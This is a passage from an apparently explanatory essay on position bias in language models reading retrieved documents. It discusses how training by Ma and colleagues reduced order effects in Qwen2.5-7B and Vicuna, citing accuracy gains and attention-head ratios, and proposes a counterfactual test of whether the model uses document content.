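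On the third view, removing an order effect is an improvement only if the order carried no information. The second proposition supports this, because it describes conditions in which an ideal reader *should* respond to position. Training a model to ignore position could therefore make it worse at reading ranked search results. But when Ma and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on documents in a search engine's real order, this training raised its accuracy by 4.0 to 5.5 points, and the model did no worse on questions where the answer was already ranked first. This suggests that the model was not making good use of the ranking before the training.

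To assess the fourth view, we need to know what the remedy changed inside the model. Ma and colleagues examined the attention heads in Vicuna that attend most to the document with the answer. After training, the ratio of position's influence to content's influence on these heads fell from 1.15 to 0.72, so content now outweighed position. Most of the improvement came from what earlier layers passed on to these heads, while the extra attention that the causal mask gives to early tokens stayed the same. A defender of the fourth view would hope for this kind of change, but the model could still misuse what a document says even if a head selects it for its content. Researchers could test this by changing a fact in the document and checking whether the answer changes as it should wherever the document is placed.
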